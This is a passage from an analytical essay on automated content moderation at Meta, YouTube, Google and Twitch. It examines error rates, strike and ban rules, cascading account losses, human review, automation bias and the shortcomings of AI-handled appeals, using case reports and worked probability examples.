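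Making 13% fewer mistakes per decision could easily coincide with more wrongful removals overall. If the AI makes twice as many decisions as the staff did, the number of mistakes rises by 74%. The AI would also look better in the comparison if Meta gave it the clear cases and left the hard ones to people, which is a common way to divide the work. And if "mistakes" includes missed violations, the figure may not describe innocent users at all.

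A fair test would give the software and the moderators the same random sample of cases, with realistic time limits for the moderators. People outside Meta would then judge the decisions without knowing whether software or a moderator had made each one. They would report wrongful removals, missed violations and wrongful account closures separately.

### Errors by language and group

A good average can also hide a high error rate for a minority of users. Suppose 95% of a platform's removals are in widely spoken languages, where its precision is 93%, and the other 5% are in a language its software handles badly, where precision is 60%. The overall precision is still about 91%, close to Meta's figure, even though four in ten removals in that language are wrong.

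In 2022 the consultancy BSR published a review, commissioned by Meta, of the company's moderation during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Gaza. It found that, relative to the number of users, Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, and that it had missed more violations in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew.

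Errors can also depend on which group a message is about. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested AutoMod, a tool that streamers on Twitch can use to filter their live chat. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets to private streams. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful messages, and 12.3% of those about race, ethnicity or religion. When the researchers added slurs to hateful messages that had got through, AutoMod blocked all of them.

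AutoMod's reliance on particular words also produced false positives. It blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to educate people or to express pride in a group. Members of the groups that the filter is meant to protect are the most likely to write such messages. Shukla and colleagues cite a study by Hartmann and colleagues (2025) that found similar errors in moderation tools that companies sell to other websites. Most of those tools missed hate expressed without slurs, and wrongly flagged both slurs that a group had reclaimed and replies to hate speech.

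The 89.5% figure is not AutoMod's error rate in an ordinary chat, because the researchers chose difficult messages and some of the datasets were artificial. The tests date from December 2024 and January 2025, and newer tools built on large language models probably handle context better. Researchers can check this much more easily on Twitch, where they can set up private streams, than on most other platforms.

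Appeals are a poor way to find these gaps. People who can't read the notice or write an appeal in their own language are less likely to win a reversal, so counting reversals misses a larger share of the wrong decisions against them, though they may most need those errors counted. Random samples may include too few cases in small languages to measure the gaps. A company that checks 10,000 removals worldwide may include only a few in such a language.

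One solution is to publish error rates for each language, which the Digital Services Act requires for the EU's 24 official ones. In the reports that Trujillo and colleagues examined, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Figures by country can't separate German speakers in Berlin from Turkish or Arabic speakers there. Arabic and Hebrew aren't official EU languages, so even full compliance would not show whether Meta has closed the gap that BSR found.

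## From one flagged item to a lost account

Someone whose post is wrongly flagged may lose only the post, or they may lose their account and everything stored in it. The outcome depends heavily on the platform's rules about how many violations it takes to lose an account, how long each one counts, and what else closes at the same time.

### Meta's two tracks

Meta can terminate an account for posting prohibited content either when the account's strikes reach a limit or after a single violation that Meta considers egregious.

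According to Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike on Facebook usually brings a warning, and the second to sixth bring temporary limits on features such as posting in groups. The seventh strike stops the user from posting or commenting for a day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven and the tenth for 30. More serious violations can bring extra restrictions, such as a ban on livestreaming, from the first strike.

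Strikes expire after a year, as Meta's *Counting strikes* explains, and Meta doesn't usually give one for a post more than 90 days old. Someone whom the software wrongly flags now and then should therefore never reach the more severe penalties. Since 2024 Meta has also let users erase a first strike by taking a training course, except for serious violations, according to The Washington Times (2024). An innocent user can easily clear a strike this way, but Meta presumably then records them as a violator who has learned the rules, when it should record a false positive.

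For an egregious violation, Meta skips its usual escalating penalties. It told the Oversight Board that content involving high-risk drugs or human exploitation can qualify, in addition to child sexual exploitation content. Reviewers weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board considers extremely broad.

Users can also lose accounts without posting anything prohibited. Meta says in *Disabling accounts* that it may disable an account because its owner liked or saved violating content, or belonged to a group that Meta removed for a serious violation. People may join a group long before anyone posts illegal material in it, so membership alone seems weak evidence for a permanent ban.

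### The Oversight Board's first decision on a ban

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board published its first decision on a terminated account. It had previously ruled only on individual pieces of content. The case concerned the Instagram user who had posted a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta referred the two threats to the Board with three other posts: a sexual slur against the same journalist, an anti-gay slur against politicians, and a photo of a couple who appeared to be having oral sex on public transport.

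Meta employees escalated the journalist's complaints twice. After the first escalation, Meta removed the sexual slur and gave the account a strike. It identified the threats and terminated the account only after the second escalation. The account was then close to the number of strikes required for termination but had not reached it, so Meta treated the threats as egregious.

The Board upheld the ban. It judged that the images were credible threats to shoot the journalist and encouraged others to do so, and it found no sign that they were figurative. They also added nothing to public debate that might have justified leaving them up. Meta had already restricted the account ten times, including seven times for 30 days each, and these warnings had failed. The Board concluded that a permanent ban was the least intrusive way to keep the journalist safe.

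That conclusion seems right, but the ten restrictions were a poor test of milder penalties. They only stopped the user from livestreaming, and he had made his threats in ordinary posts, which he could still publish. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for violations, so it has no penalty there between a livestreaming restriction and termination. Instagram offers livestreaming only to accounts with more than 1,000 followers, and many of those never use it. The restriction therefore has no effect on many users, and the first penalty they feel may be a ban. The Lebanese digital rights group SMEX points out that Meta's published rules don't explain this.

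The Board also found Meta's published thresholds contradictory. In *Disabling accounts*, Meta warns of 30-day posting blocks and possible account removal after five strikes, but in *Restricting accounts* it says these blocks start only at ten. Neither gives a fixed number of strikes for removal. A Facebook user with six strikes therefore can't tell whether the next one will lead to a one-day posting block or the loss of the account.

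McConnell complains that the line between a "severe" violation, which brings a heavier strike, and an "egregious" one is also unclear. For example, Meta listed breaches of its policy on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity among the Instagram account's earlier violations, yet the account had survived them. Meta may well have been right to treat those breaches as less grave, but someone who learns only that they have broken this policy can't tell whether they will get a strike or lose their account.

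Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the industry and made no formal recommendations to Meta. The ban was also easy to defend, because Meta chose the case, the threats were plain, and people had reviewed the account before Meta closed it. The Board did not have to decide what should happen when software bans someone who has done nothing wrong.

The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced on 2 December a case about an Instagram account that Meta had disabled. The account's profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and its name included a racial slur. Two users had reported the account, and a human reviewer found the violation. Meta says that it would have removed only the photo if it had been an ordinary post, but that using it as a profile picture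 signalled support for the group. The account had posted nothing else, so the case should help establish how much a platform may infer about an account's purpose from one picture.

### YouTube's three strikes

YouTube counts copyright strikes separately from strikes under its own content rules, the Community Guidelines. Copyright strikes expire after 90 days, according to YouTube's *Copyright strike basics*. At three copyright strikes, YouTube may terminate the account and any associated channels. It also removes all the account's videos and bars the owner from creating new channels.

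| System | First violation | Before termination | Termination | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Usually a warning | Feature limits, then posting blocks of 1 to 30 days | No fixed number published | 1 year |
| Instagram | Usually a warning | Livestreaming restrictions | No fixed number published | 1 year |
| YouTube Community Guidelines | Usually a warning | Posting freezes of 1 week, then 2 weeks | Possible at 3 strikes | 90 days |
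| YouTube copyright | A strike and a short course | A 7-day livestreaming restriction, if the removed video was live | Possible at 3 strikes | 90 days |

For severe abuse under the Community Guidelines, YouTube can terminate a channel immediately, much as Meta can for an egregious violation.

YouTube's copyright rules include a safeguard that Meta could usefully copy. Channels in its Partner Program, which shares advertising revenue with creators, get a seven-day grace period after a third strike. If the owner submits enough counter-notifications to bring the strike count below three, and YouTube forwards them to the claimants, the channel stays up until those disputes end. But only partners get the grace period, so a small channel outside the program may have to contest the strikes after losing its videos.

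### How likely are three false flags?

Suppose someone posts 1,000 innocent items a year, and software wrongly flags 1 innocent item in 10,000. If the errors are independent, then

P(at least one false flag) = 1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

The average number of false flags is 0.1 a year. The Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events, gives the chance of several:

P(three or more) ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2) ≈ 0.015%

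Among a million people like this, about 95,000 would get at least one false flag in a year, and they would all lose their accounts if one flag were enough to close an account. Under a three-strike rule, only the 150 or so people who got three or more false flags would lose theirs, even with the same software. If strikes also expired after 90 days, that number would fall to about two dozen, because all three flags would have to come within a 90-day period.

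Real errors are correlated, because software that misreads one picture will probably misread similar ones. Suppose the same person posts in batches of ten similar items, such as photos of one art exhibition, and the software flags either the whole batch or none of it. The false positive rate is still 1 in 10,000, but the person now posts only 100 batches a year, so the chance of getting any false flags falls to about 1%. But everyone who gets one gets at least ten, so the chance of three or more is also about 1%, over 60 times higher than before. About 10,000 of the million people would lose their accounts.

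Meta reduces this risk a little. If it removes several items at once without notifying the user each time, it may count them as a single strike. That helps a photographer who uploads the whole exhibition in one evening, but not one who posts a picture from it every week. A platform could go further by treating flags on similar items as one possible violation until a person has reviewed them.

Error rates also vary between people. In *Urgent Appeal for Account Reinstatement* (2026), an unverified post on a Google Cloud forum, a paediatric urologist says that Google disabled his account of more than 20 years because its software misclassified medical files. Suppose the software wrongly flags 1 in 200 of such a doctor's files, and he adds 1,000 a year. Even if the errors are otherwise independent, his chance of three or more false flags in a year is about 88%. The platform's average error rate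 could still be 1 in 10,000 if people like him were 1% of users and the rate for everyone else was about 1 in 20,000.

Repeated false copyright strikes may come from a person, since someone who files one false notice against a channel can easily file two more. This is partly why the threats against the *Minecraft* YouTubers were so effective.

### How a ban spreads

Google says that a person who loses a Google account can't use any of the company's services, or the "Sign in with Google" button on other companies' websites. Consider a photographer who stores her portfolio in Google Drive, writes to clients from Gmail and signs in to her accounting software with Google. If Google disables her account over one picture in the portfolio, she also loses contact with her clients. She may lose access to her invoices too, even though the accounting company has no complaint against her, because any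 password-reset email it sends will go to an inbox she can't open.

A company has some reason to close a user's whole account rather than block a single service. If Google barred an abuser from only one storage service, he could move his files to another, and a fraudster could carry on by email. That risk justifies a broad ban for someone who is clearly dangerous, but it is a weak reason to close a parent's email over a single disputed photo.

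A penalty on one account can also extend to the user's other accounts. When Meta banned the user who had threatened the journalist, it also disabled his linked accounts, two of which had targeted her too. That was sensible, because he could have used any of them to repeat the threats. But if the original ban is a mistake, the user wrongly loses the linked accounts as well. In a comment on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026), a user describes losing a Threads account and an Instagram account more than 15 years old together, after copyright complaints.

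Businesses on Facebook are exposed through the people who manage their pages and groups. If a manager gets a strike for something they post to a page or group, it may also count against that page or group. A member's violating post can count against the group too if an administrator approved it. If a page's only administrator loses their personal account, the business may be unable to manage the page.

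On YouTube, a ban can affect people who had no part in the original violation. If a user gets around a penalty by using another channel, YouTube may terminate all their channels, along with any in which they are "repeatedly or prominently featured". If a banned presenter becomes a regular guest on a friend's show, YouTube could therefore terminate the friend's channel too.

### What reinstatement can repair

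Getting the account back repairs some losses much better than others.

| Loss | Example | What reinstatement can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Email, messages, sign-ins elsewhere | Restores future access, but not missed events or deadlines |
| Data | Photos, documents, contacts | Restores whatever the company has kept |
| Income | Sales, bookings, advertising revenue | Lets earning resume, but seldom replaces lost income |
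| Reputation | Clients suspect fraud or abuse | Helps only with people who learn that the ban was wrong |
| Police attention | A report, a search, an interview | Almost nothing, because the police act separately |

A short ban can do lasting damage if it comes at the wrong time. On Saturday 17 October 2026, Meta disabled the Instagram account of No Kings, a movement against some of President Trump's policies. The movement had scheduled nationwide protests for that weekend, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that Meta apologised on the Monday and blamed automated systems that had reacted to unusually high activity. The account was restored, but organisers had lost hours in which they could have used it to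 reach people.

The No Kings account had not accumulated strikes or posted anything egregious. The Korea Times reports that the systems targeted accounts with very frequent posts, shares or comments, while The National quotes a Meta spokesman who attributed the error mainly to a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour. An account helping to organise a national protest is likely to be unusually busy by either measure. The Oversight Board thought Meta could probably have prevented the error by including No Kings in cross-check, a programme that gives selected accounts extra review. Cross-check would protect prominent campaigns, but a local group with a few hundred followers would probably not qualify.

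The time to recover data is also limited. If an appeal fails and the owner takes no further action, Google permanently disables the account and considers it for deletion. Someone cleared by the police a year later may get back an empty account, or may not get the account back at all.

Police attention is the consequence that reinstatement does least to remedy. After reporting CSAM to the authorities, Google keeps the material for a period, even if the user gets the account back. Reopening Mark's and Cassio's accounts could not have undone the police investigations.

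### Narrower penalties

A platform may have to stop a harm within minutes, but it has more time to decide whether to ban the user permanently. Pausing uploads, as Discord meant to do in 2026, stops a user from posting more images while staff check the flagged one. If the software was wrong, the user loses a few hours of posting. The pause won't protect anyone from private threats unless it also covers messages.

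Another option is to disable only the service where the violation happened, which Google already reserves the right to do. If it had disabled only Mark's photo storage, he would have kept the email and phone number through which the police tried to reach him. A suspected hijacking, which apparently prompted the Dunnagan lockout, still calls for a full lock, because a thief could do serious damage through the email account alone.

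The Oversight Board suggests making Instagram accounts read-only for a set period. Unlike a livestreaming restriction, this would directly stop the owner from posting threats or spam, but the owner could still read messages and save photos. It would be a bad penalty for someone who collects abuse images, because it would let them keep viewing the images.

For egregious violations with mitigating factors, the Board suggests a longer, fixed-term suspension. Meta's *Restricting accounts by public figures* already sets out restrictions of one month to two years for public figures who incite or celebrate violence during civil unrest. The public's particular interest in hearing from political leaders hardly explains why only they should have a fixed-term alternative to a permanent ban.

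Even a justified ban does not have to destroy the user's data. Google's published policy warns that it may refuse a download from a disabled account after child exploitation violations, account hijackings or legal requests. Google added that warning on 26 August 2021, six months after it closed the two fathers' accounts. Contacts, calendars and ordinary text documents are much less likely than photos to include illegal material, so Google could release those first and hold back the images until someone has reviewed them.

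### Do gradual penalties protect offenders?

Every extra step before a ban gives a real offender another chance to hurt somebody. Under Facebook's published penalty system, a user can break the rules nine times before receiving a 30-day block. Meta let the user who threatened the journalist keep his account through ten restrictions, and she suffered much of the resulting harm.

Meta's own data offers some support for leniency. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), then Meta's vice president of content policy, reported that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. She took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. But the figure can include only violations that Meta detected, and it presumably counts wrongly flagged users as successes, although they had no bad behaviour to correct. She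 also gave no comparable figure for users who received harsher penalties, so the data doesn't show that warnings work better.

But harsher penalties short of a ban can backfire. Bickert wrote that Facebook's earlier 30-day blocks made it harder to spot patterns of violations and sometimes let bad actors stay on the site longer. A blocked user can't earn new strikes by posting, while old strikes get closer to expiring. Meta could avoid part of this problem by pausing the one-year expiry period during a suspension, as YouTube does during its seven-day grace period.

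The objection is strongest against requiring a slow series of escalating penalties before a dangerous user can be banned. It is much weaker against freezing the account immediately and deciding on termination later, because a freeze prevents the next threat as quickly as a ban does. A mistaken freeze also does less harm than a mistaken ban, so a platform can reasonably freeze an account on weaker evidence. *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, by Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends considering temporary restrictions while a permanent ban is under review. Such a restriction would have helped the journalist only if Meta had noticed the threats, and it reviewed neither of them promptly. Her case supports faster detection at least as much as harsher penalties.

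Fake accounts need different treatment. One person can use a script to create hundreds of accounts a second, as Skeadas and colleagues note, and no company could have staff review each one before closing it. Skeadas and colleagues would ideally reserve mandatory human review for established accounts run by people, and accept that platforms may have to ban the rest in bulk. An account that is ten minutes old holds no family photos, so a mistaken ban does its owner little harm. But this rule would make stolen older accounts more valuable to spammers, so platforms that adopted it would also need to protect older accounts better against hijacking.

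## Human review and appeals

A milder penalty limits the damage from a mistake, but someone still has to find the mistake and undo it. Platforms often cite human review as the safeguard. How well it protects an innocent user depends on when the review happens, what the reviewer knows, and what the reviewer is allowed to do.

### When a person examines the case

| Time of human review | What the user loses meanwhile | Main weakness |
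|---|---|---|
| Before the penalty | Nothing | A real violation stays up until a reviewer reaches it |
| After the penalty, without an appeal | The post or account | The wait may be long |
| Only after an appeal | The post or account | People who can't or don't appeal get no review |

A brief freeze while staff check the case, as Discord intended in 2026, gets most of the benefit of early review.

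To correct an error, a reviewer needs the evidence behind the penalty, the user's explanation, enough time to consider both, and the authority to overrule the first decision. Google's specialists didn't have Mark's explanation. The staff who refused his appeals did, but they presumably lacked the authority or willingness to act on it. Reviewers are often short of time too. The moderators Blackwell describes have a few seconds for each decision, which may be enough to recognise nudity but not to read a doctor's letter or compare a suspicious login with ten years of earlier ones.

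A support system that can return an account to a locked-out owner may also give one to a thief. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. Companies therefore have a reason to limit what their support can do.

The Oversight Board has also asked Meta to send appeals to a different human reviewer from the one who made the first decision. According to Denver7, Meta replied that extending this to more of its work could create an "increased operational burden".

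A rough calculation suggests that human review of appeals is manageable, at least in Europe. EU users contested 165 million decisions in two years, or about 226,000 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 2,700 people working seven hours every day, or roughly 4,000 staff after allowing for weekends and holidays. That total covers all the platforms, while Blackwell cites a Meta figure of 40,000 people for its safety and security team alone. The real workload would be higher, because a better appeals process would attract more appeals and spammers could submit them by script. Even so, the number of appeals is a weaker excuse for avoiding human review than the number of uploads.

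### YouTube without most of its reviewers

The pandemic created a natural experiment that lets outsiders compare results before and after a change in human review. When YouTube sent its reviewers home in March 2020, it had to choose between removing fewer videos and letting software remove more without human review. YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it had chosen to remove more, knowing that it would take down some videos that broke no rules.

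| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | About 6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | About 41,000 | About 161,000 |

The appeal counts come from MyJoyOnline, and the 161,000 reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The 6 million figure is an estimate based on the report in The Jakarta Post's *YouTube video removals soar as software enforces rules* (2020) that removals nearly doubled. According to YouTube's blog, they more than doubled, which would put the earlier figure slightly lower.

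Users appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters, but twice as many of their appeals succeeded in the second, and reinstatements rose from about 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. A company that tracked only its appeal rate would have seen hardly any change while its decisions were getting worse.

The 161,000 reinstatements are a minimum count of the second quarter's mistakes, because over 97% of removals went unchallenged. If the unchallenged removals had been wrong as often as the challenged ones, there would have been more than 5 million mistakes, but that estimate is surely too high.

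YouTube wrote that in its normal procedure, reviewers look at videos flagged by software and find every quarter that millions of them don't break the rules. The software was evidently wrong very often, but this did little harm as long as a person checked before removal. Appeals could not replace that check, because they restored only 161,000 videos.

The experiment's figures combine the effect of having fewer reviewers with that of YouTube's decision to accept lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. People may also have uploaded different things during lockdowns, and YouTube assigned extra resources to appeals, which could have raised the success rate by itself.

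YouTube limited the harm by not issuing strikes for videos removed without human review, unless it was very confident that a video broke the rules. This made creators much less likely to lose a channel because of a software error, though they could still lose a video.

By September YouTube planned to give people a larger role again, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020), which cited a Financial Times story and whose headline linked the change to excessive enforcement by AI. YouTube had already said that it needed human reviewers to train and check its software, and that it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they mattered most. Claire Wardle, co-founder of the non-profit First Draft, told the Financial Times that AI had become good at detecting violence and pornography but struggled with material such as a rambling three-hour conspiracy video,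 which even people find hard to judge.

Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer at the time, defended the software by pointing out that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. These figures are good evidence that the software acted quickly, which matters greatly for a video of a killing, but they don't show that it was accurate, because most innocent videos also have few views in their first minutes.

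The title of York and McSherry (2020), *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, set out EFF's conditions for the emergency measures. YouTube's measures turned out to be at least partly temporary, but Meta's later move towards AI was a long-term plan.

### Do reviewers overrule the software?

Human review is worth little if the reviewer simply agrees with the automated decision, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 flight-simulation experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those participants missed events the aid did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice even when other, accurate instruments showed it was wrong. Participants without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

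Content moderators do a different job, but their working conditions could easily encourage the same habit. They have little time, most flags may be correct, and a reviewer who reinstates a real abuser probably gets into more trouble than one who confirms a wrongful ban.

If a company measures its software's accuracy by how often human reviewers agree with it, the software will look more accurate when reviewers defer to it instead of checking carefully. Suppose the software flags 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are innocent, and reviewers always uphold the 900 correct flags. Careful reviewers who clear 80 of the innocent accounts will agree with the software 92% of the time. Careless reviewers who clear only 10 will agree with it 99% of the time.

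Google's reviewers rejected a very low share of hash matches in the EU, probably because the matching is good, since comparing two copies of a picture is easy. But the low share can't by itself rule out reviewers deferring to the software. YouTube's millions of cleared videos show that reviewers overrule software on a large scale in some conditions. A company could test its own reviewers by mixing items it knows to be innocent into the queue, without showing the software's verdict, and counting how many they clear.

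### Meta's bans in 2025

In the spring and summer of 2025, many Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had closed their accounts for no reason. The company's notices often accused them of child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people contacted the BBC, according to CTV News' *Meta accounts being disabled for unclear reasons*, and some feared the police would get involved.

TechRound reports that in June Meta admitted it had wrongly removed some Facebook Groups but denied any wider problem. Meta did not explain the account bans. The OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (2025) goes further than Meta's admission and attributes both the group and the account suspensions to a malfunctioning AI system, but it is an AI-generated summary of press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1219* records only that experts thought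 overreliance on AI was a likely cause.

That summer Meta also announced that it had removed 600,000 accounts linked to predatory behaviour. Charles Fossett-Lee, who runs a children's gymnastics business in Santa Barbara, believes that Meta mistakenly removed his accounts as part of this campaign. He lost the business's Facebook and Instagram pages, his personal account and an Instagram account for his dog. ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts* (2025) reports that his appeals failed and that he recovered the accounts only with the station's help.

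A classifier might misread a gym's photos of small children, but Meta did not confirm that this was the cause. If Meta was right about 99% of the 600,000 accounts, it still banned 6,000 innocent people, who faced a terrible accusation. That is many times the number who contacted the BBC, so the complaints are compatible with a low error rate.

Human review did not always help. One man appealed his Instagram ban, and the BBC understood that a human moderator had double-checked his case in June and found a breach. At the end of July Instagram restored the account and apologised, telling him he had done nothing wrong. According to the BBC report quoted on Slashdot, Meta banned him again, this time on Facebook too, hours after the BBC asked about him. His Facebook account was restored two days later, but his Instagram account stayed closed.

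Several other people lost an account again after Meta had restored it. *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* (Knowles, February 2026) describes the case of Natalie Martinez, a mother near Chicago. Meta closed an account promoting her son's football team and then her other accounts, which cut her off from a support group for her daughter's diabetes. She won an ordinary appeal in three days, lost the account again, and won a second appeal.

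Such repeated bans probably happened because Meta restored the account without correcting whatever had triggered the first ban. If a classifier gives a family photo a high score, it will score the photo just as high on the next scan. A platform can prevent this by recording the reversal and requiring new evidence before it acts against the same account for the same reason. Meta hasn't explained the repeated bans, though, so some may have had separate causes.

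The four people in Knowles's report had mixed results with appeals. Martinez's appeal succeeded quickly, and one man's succeeded after three months. Michael Calabro, a photographer, recovered his accounts only after the station had spent months asking about them, and Jenna Shelton had been waiting since October. Four cases can't establish a success rate, but they show that Meta's ordinary appeals could work.

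### The shift to AI in 2026

In its March 2026 announcement on moderation and customer support, Meta said that in an early test its newer moderation systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. It also introduced an AI support assistant that usually replies in under five seconds and can explain why a post came down, list the options for appeal and track a case. Meta reported that most people who gave feedback on the assistant were satisfied. This shows little about people contesting a ban, though people who need to reset a password may well be satisfied. At launch, the assistant could help only some users in the United States and Canada who were having trouble logging in.

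In July 2026, The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* described users who lost their accounts to automated bans and then had to rely on AI to get them back. One was Camille Hanson, the English teacher in Portugal, whose husband compared the ban to somebody closing their shop overnight. Notebookcheck notes that Meta never told her which post was the problem. When Meta refused her appeal, it warned that it would permanently delete all her information.

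Hanson could not usefully answer the accusation without knowing what it referred to. If the problem was an advertisement for a course, she could have pointed to her prices and satisfied students, but if it was a link that a hacker had added, she would have needed quite different evidence.

After strangers hijacked her accounts, Athenia Rodney sent Meta her identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn. None of this worked until a newspaper intervened. In another case, Meta restored an influencer's account, banned him again days later over copyright and then reinstated him.

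Meta's main defence was that its new AI tools make fewer mistakes than its staff. It also pointed out that older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised. This is a fair answer to anyone who blames the new tools for those bans. Hanson's ban came in March, the same month as the announcement, so the planned changes could hardly have caused it. But in saying so, Meta confirmed that software banned all five accounts, and its answer does not identify who or what refused the appeals. Users cannot choose which tools Meta uses to review their accounts, so Meta has the same duty to correct mistakes whether old or new tools made them.

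On September 24, Meta closed Toronto resident Jasmine Ault's 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts, one dating from 2011 and the other for her dog. *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that she could reach only AI chatbots, which could not solve the problem. She couldn't tell her contacts that she had not blocked them.

A Facebook user told CBC News that she had stayed awake for about 26 hours trying to appeal. Meta closed the case within minutes of her appeal and barred her from appealing again, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*. The company told her that her account "doesn't follow our rules" without saying which rule. When The Canadian Press asked about her, Meta pointed to a blog post about its support tools, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026).

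Meta has not said that Ault's ban was a mistake, and outsiders can't check whether she broke a rule. The criticism of her appeal applies either way, because even someone who deserved to lose an account should be able to find out why.

### What the complaints can prove

The Oversight Board received more than 750 comments that met its terms on its first case about an account ban between 20 January and 3 February 2026. Most came from users who did not understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the reason was wrong. According to the Board, many denied ever posting anything related to child exploitation. Others blamed hackers, could not appeal at all or could not download their data. The Board had no power to hear their cases as appeals.

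In a comment published by the Oversight Board, one person said Meta had suspended an account several times and reversed each suspension after finding no violation. Meta then declared a further ban "final", and its support staff sent only template replies, the commenter said.

These comments are valuable evidence about the process, because people on several continents independently describe being given no reasons and having their appeals fail. They can't show how many bans were wrong, because people who feel wronged are the most likely to write, some of them may have broken the rules, and many who lost accounts will never have heard of the Board.

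The petitions have the same limits, since people can sign in sympathy without having lost an account. One had over 36,000 signatures in August 2025, and a similar petition, perhaps the same one, had nearly 56,000 by 30 January 2026, according to Boston 25 News' *‘More than devastating’*. The station also found more than 300 complaints against Meta from 2025 in the Massachusetts attorney general's database, but did not say how many concerned closed accounts.

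Meta closed these accounts, accused many of their owners of child exploitation, and later restored some of them, in at least one case with a clear apology. It has also admitted removing Facebook Groups by mistake.

Some users can only guess which post led Meta to act against them. Linda O'Connor, a great-grandmother in Massachusetts, suspects that Meta misread a photo of her with her first great-grandchild. Rachel Froio, who owns a restaurant, suspects the cause was a video praising her young staff with the words "love these kids". Both guesses are reasonable, but they are unconfirmed because Meta did not identify a post.

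Many users also conclude that software refused their appeals, because the answer came within minutes. They are probably often right, but a hurried moderator could be just as fast, and a refusal that takes a week, as Hanson's did, may still come from software. Only Meta can say how many of its appeals a person decides. It could also estimate its mistakes without waiting for complaints, by having independent reviewers thoroughly re-examine a random sample of refused appeals.

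### When a second automated check helps

The Oversight Board argues that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the decision through the same automated process again. This is correct in the simplest case, because a classifier that gives a photo a score of 0.9 will normally give it 0.9 again.

Using a different classifier to review appeals helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose software wrongly bans 1,000 people, all of them appeal, and a second system has a 5% chance of wrongly upholding any ban. If its errors are independent of the first system's, about 50 people stay banned. But suppose 900 of the bans came from a visual pattern that misleads both systems, such as bare skin and a small child in a close-up. The second system upholds all 900 and about 5 of the rest, so about 905 people stay banned.

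Two systems are quite likely to share such weaknesses if the same company trained them on the same labelled pictures. A human reviewer can share them too, by applying the same mistaken rule. But a person can at least notice that the rule makes no sense for the case, and can say so if the company allows it.

An automated appeal is much more useful when the software gets new information. It could read the user's explanation, check whether the login behind the violation came from an unfamiliar device, or compare the case with other recent appeals. Comparing appeals could reveal a batch of related mistakes, like the removals of the Colombian police cartoon, faster than reviewers working on separate cases could. A newer model may also correct mistakes made by an older one.

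A company can limit the danger of automating appeals by letting software grant them but requiring a person to refuse them, at least for established accounts. Innocent users with obvious cases would get their accounts back in seconds, and reviewers could concentrate on the rest. This is less suitable for suspected hijackings or serious abuse, because criminals would try to fool the software. In those cases, software could collect the evidence and people could decide the appeal.

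The Board also favours using AI in appeals to make reviews more accurate and to consider what users have written, with priority for human review in borderline cases. It thinks this matters most when a single violation can close an account. That seems right, but it depends on recognising borderline cases, and a classifier that misclassifies a family photo with high confidence will not mark it as one.

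### What makes an appeal seem fair

Being able to appeal a decision is not enough to make people trust it. Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios tested several forms of appeal in an online experiment on content moderation, published in 2020. None of them made participants see the automated decision as fairer, or feel more in control, than having no appeal. In their appeals, participants disputed the decision itself and also objected to the use of automation and to inconsistent enforcement.

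An appeal that restores a wrongly closed account is still useful, whether or not the user thinks well of the company afterwards. But the experiment suggests that a company can't repair a process people distrust just by redesigning the form.

Users' complaints about Meta concern more basic problems. In a comment to the Oversight Board (2026), a researcher reports that people she studied called the appeals "dysfunctional". Often the appeal button did nothing or led to a blank page. Others had to prove their identity, and Meta then rejected their documents. Amy Kline and Mackenzie Blake, whose Instagram accounts Meta disabled over alleged child exploitation, never got a clear explanation. Blake told WMAR-2 News (*Locked out of Instagram or Facebook?*) that Meta had cited privacy and security, although the account was her own.

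A company can usually give the rule, the date and the type of activity without revealing its fraud signals or showing an abuse image to the person accused of posting it. Platforms have reason to keep those signals secret, and showing the image would be wrong and perhaps illegal. A notice saying "You uploaded an image on 4 May that we believe shows child abuse" would have let Rodney explain that she did not control her account that day.

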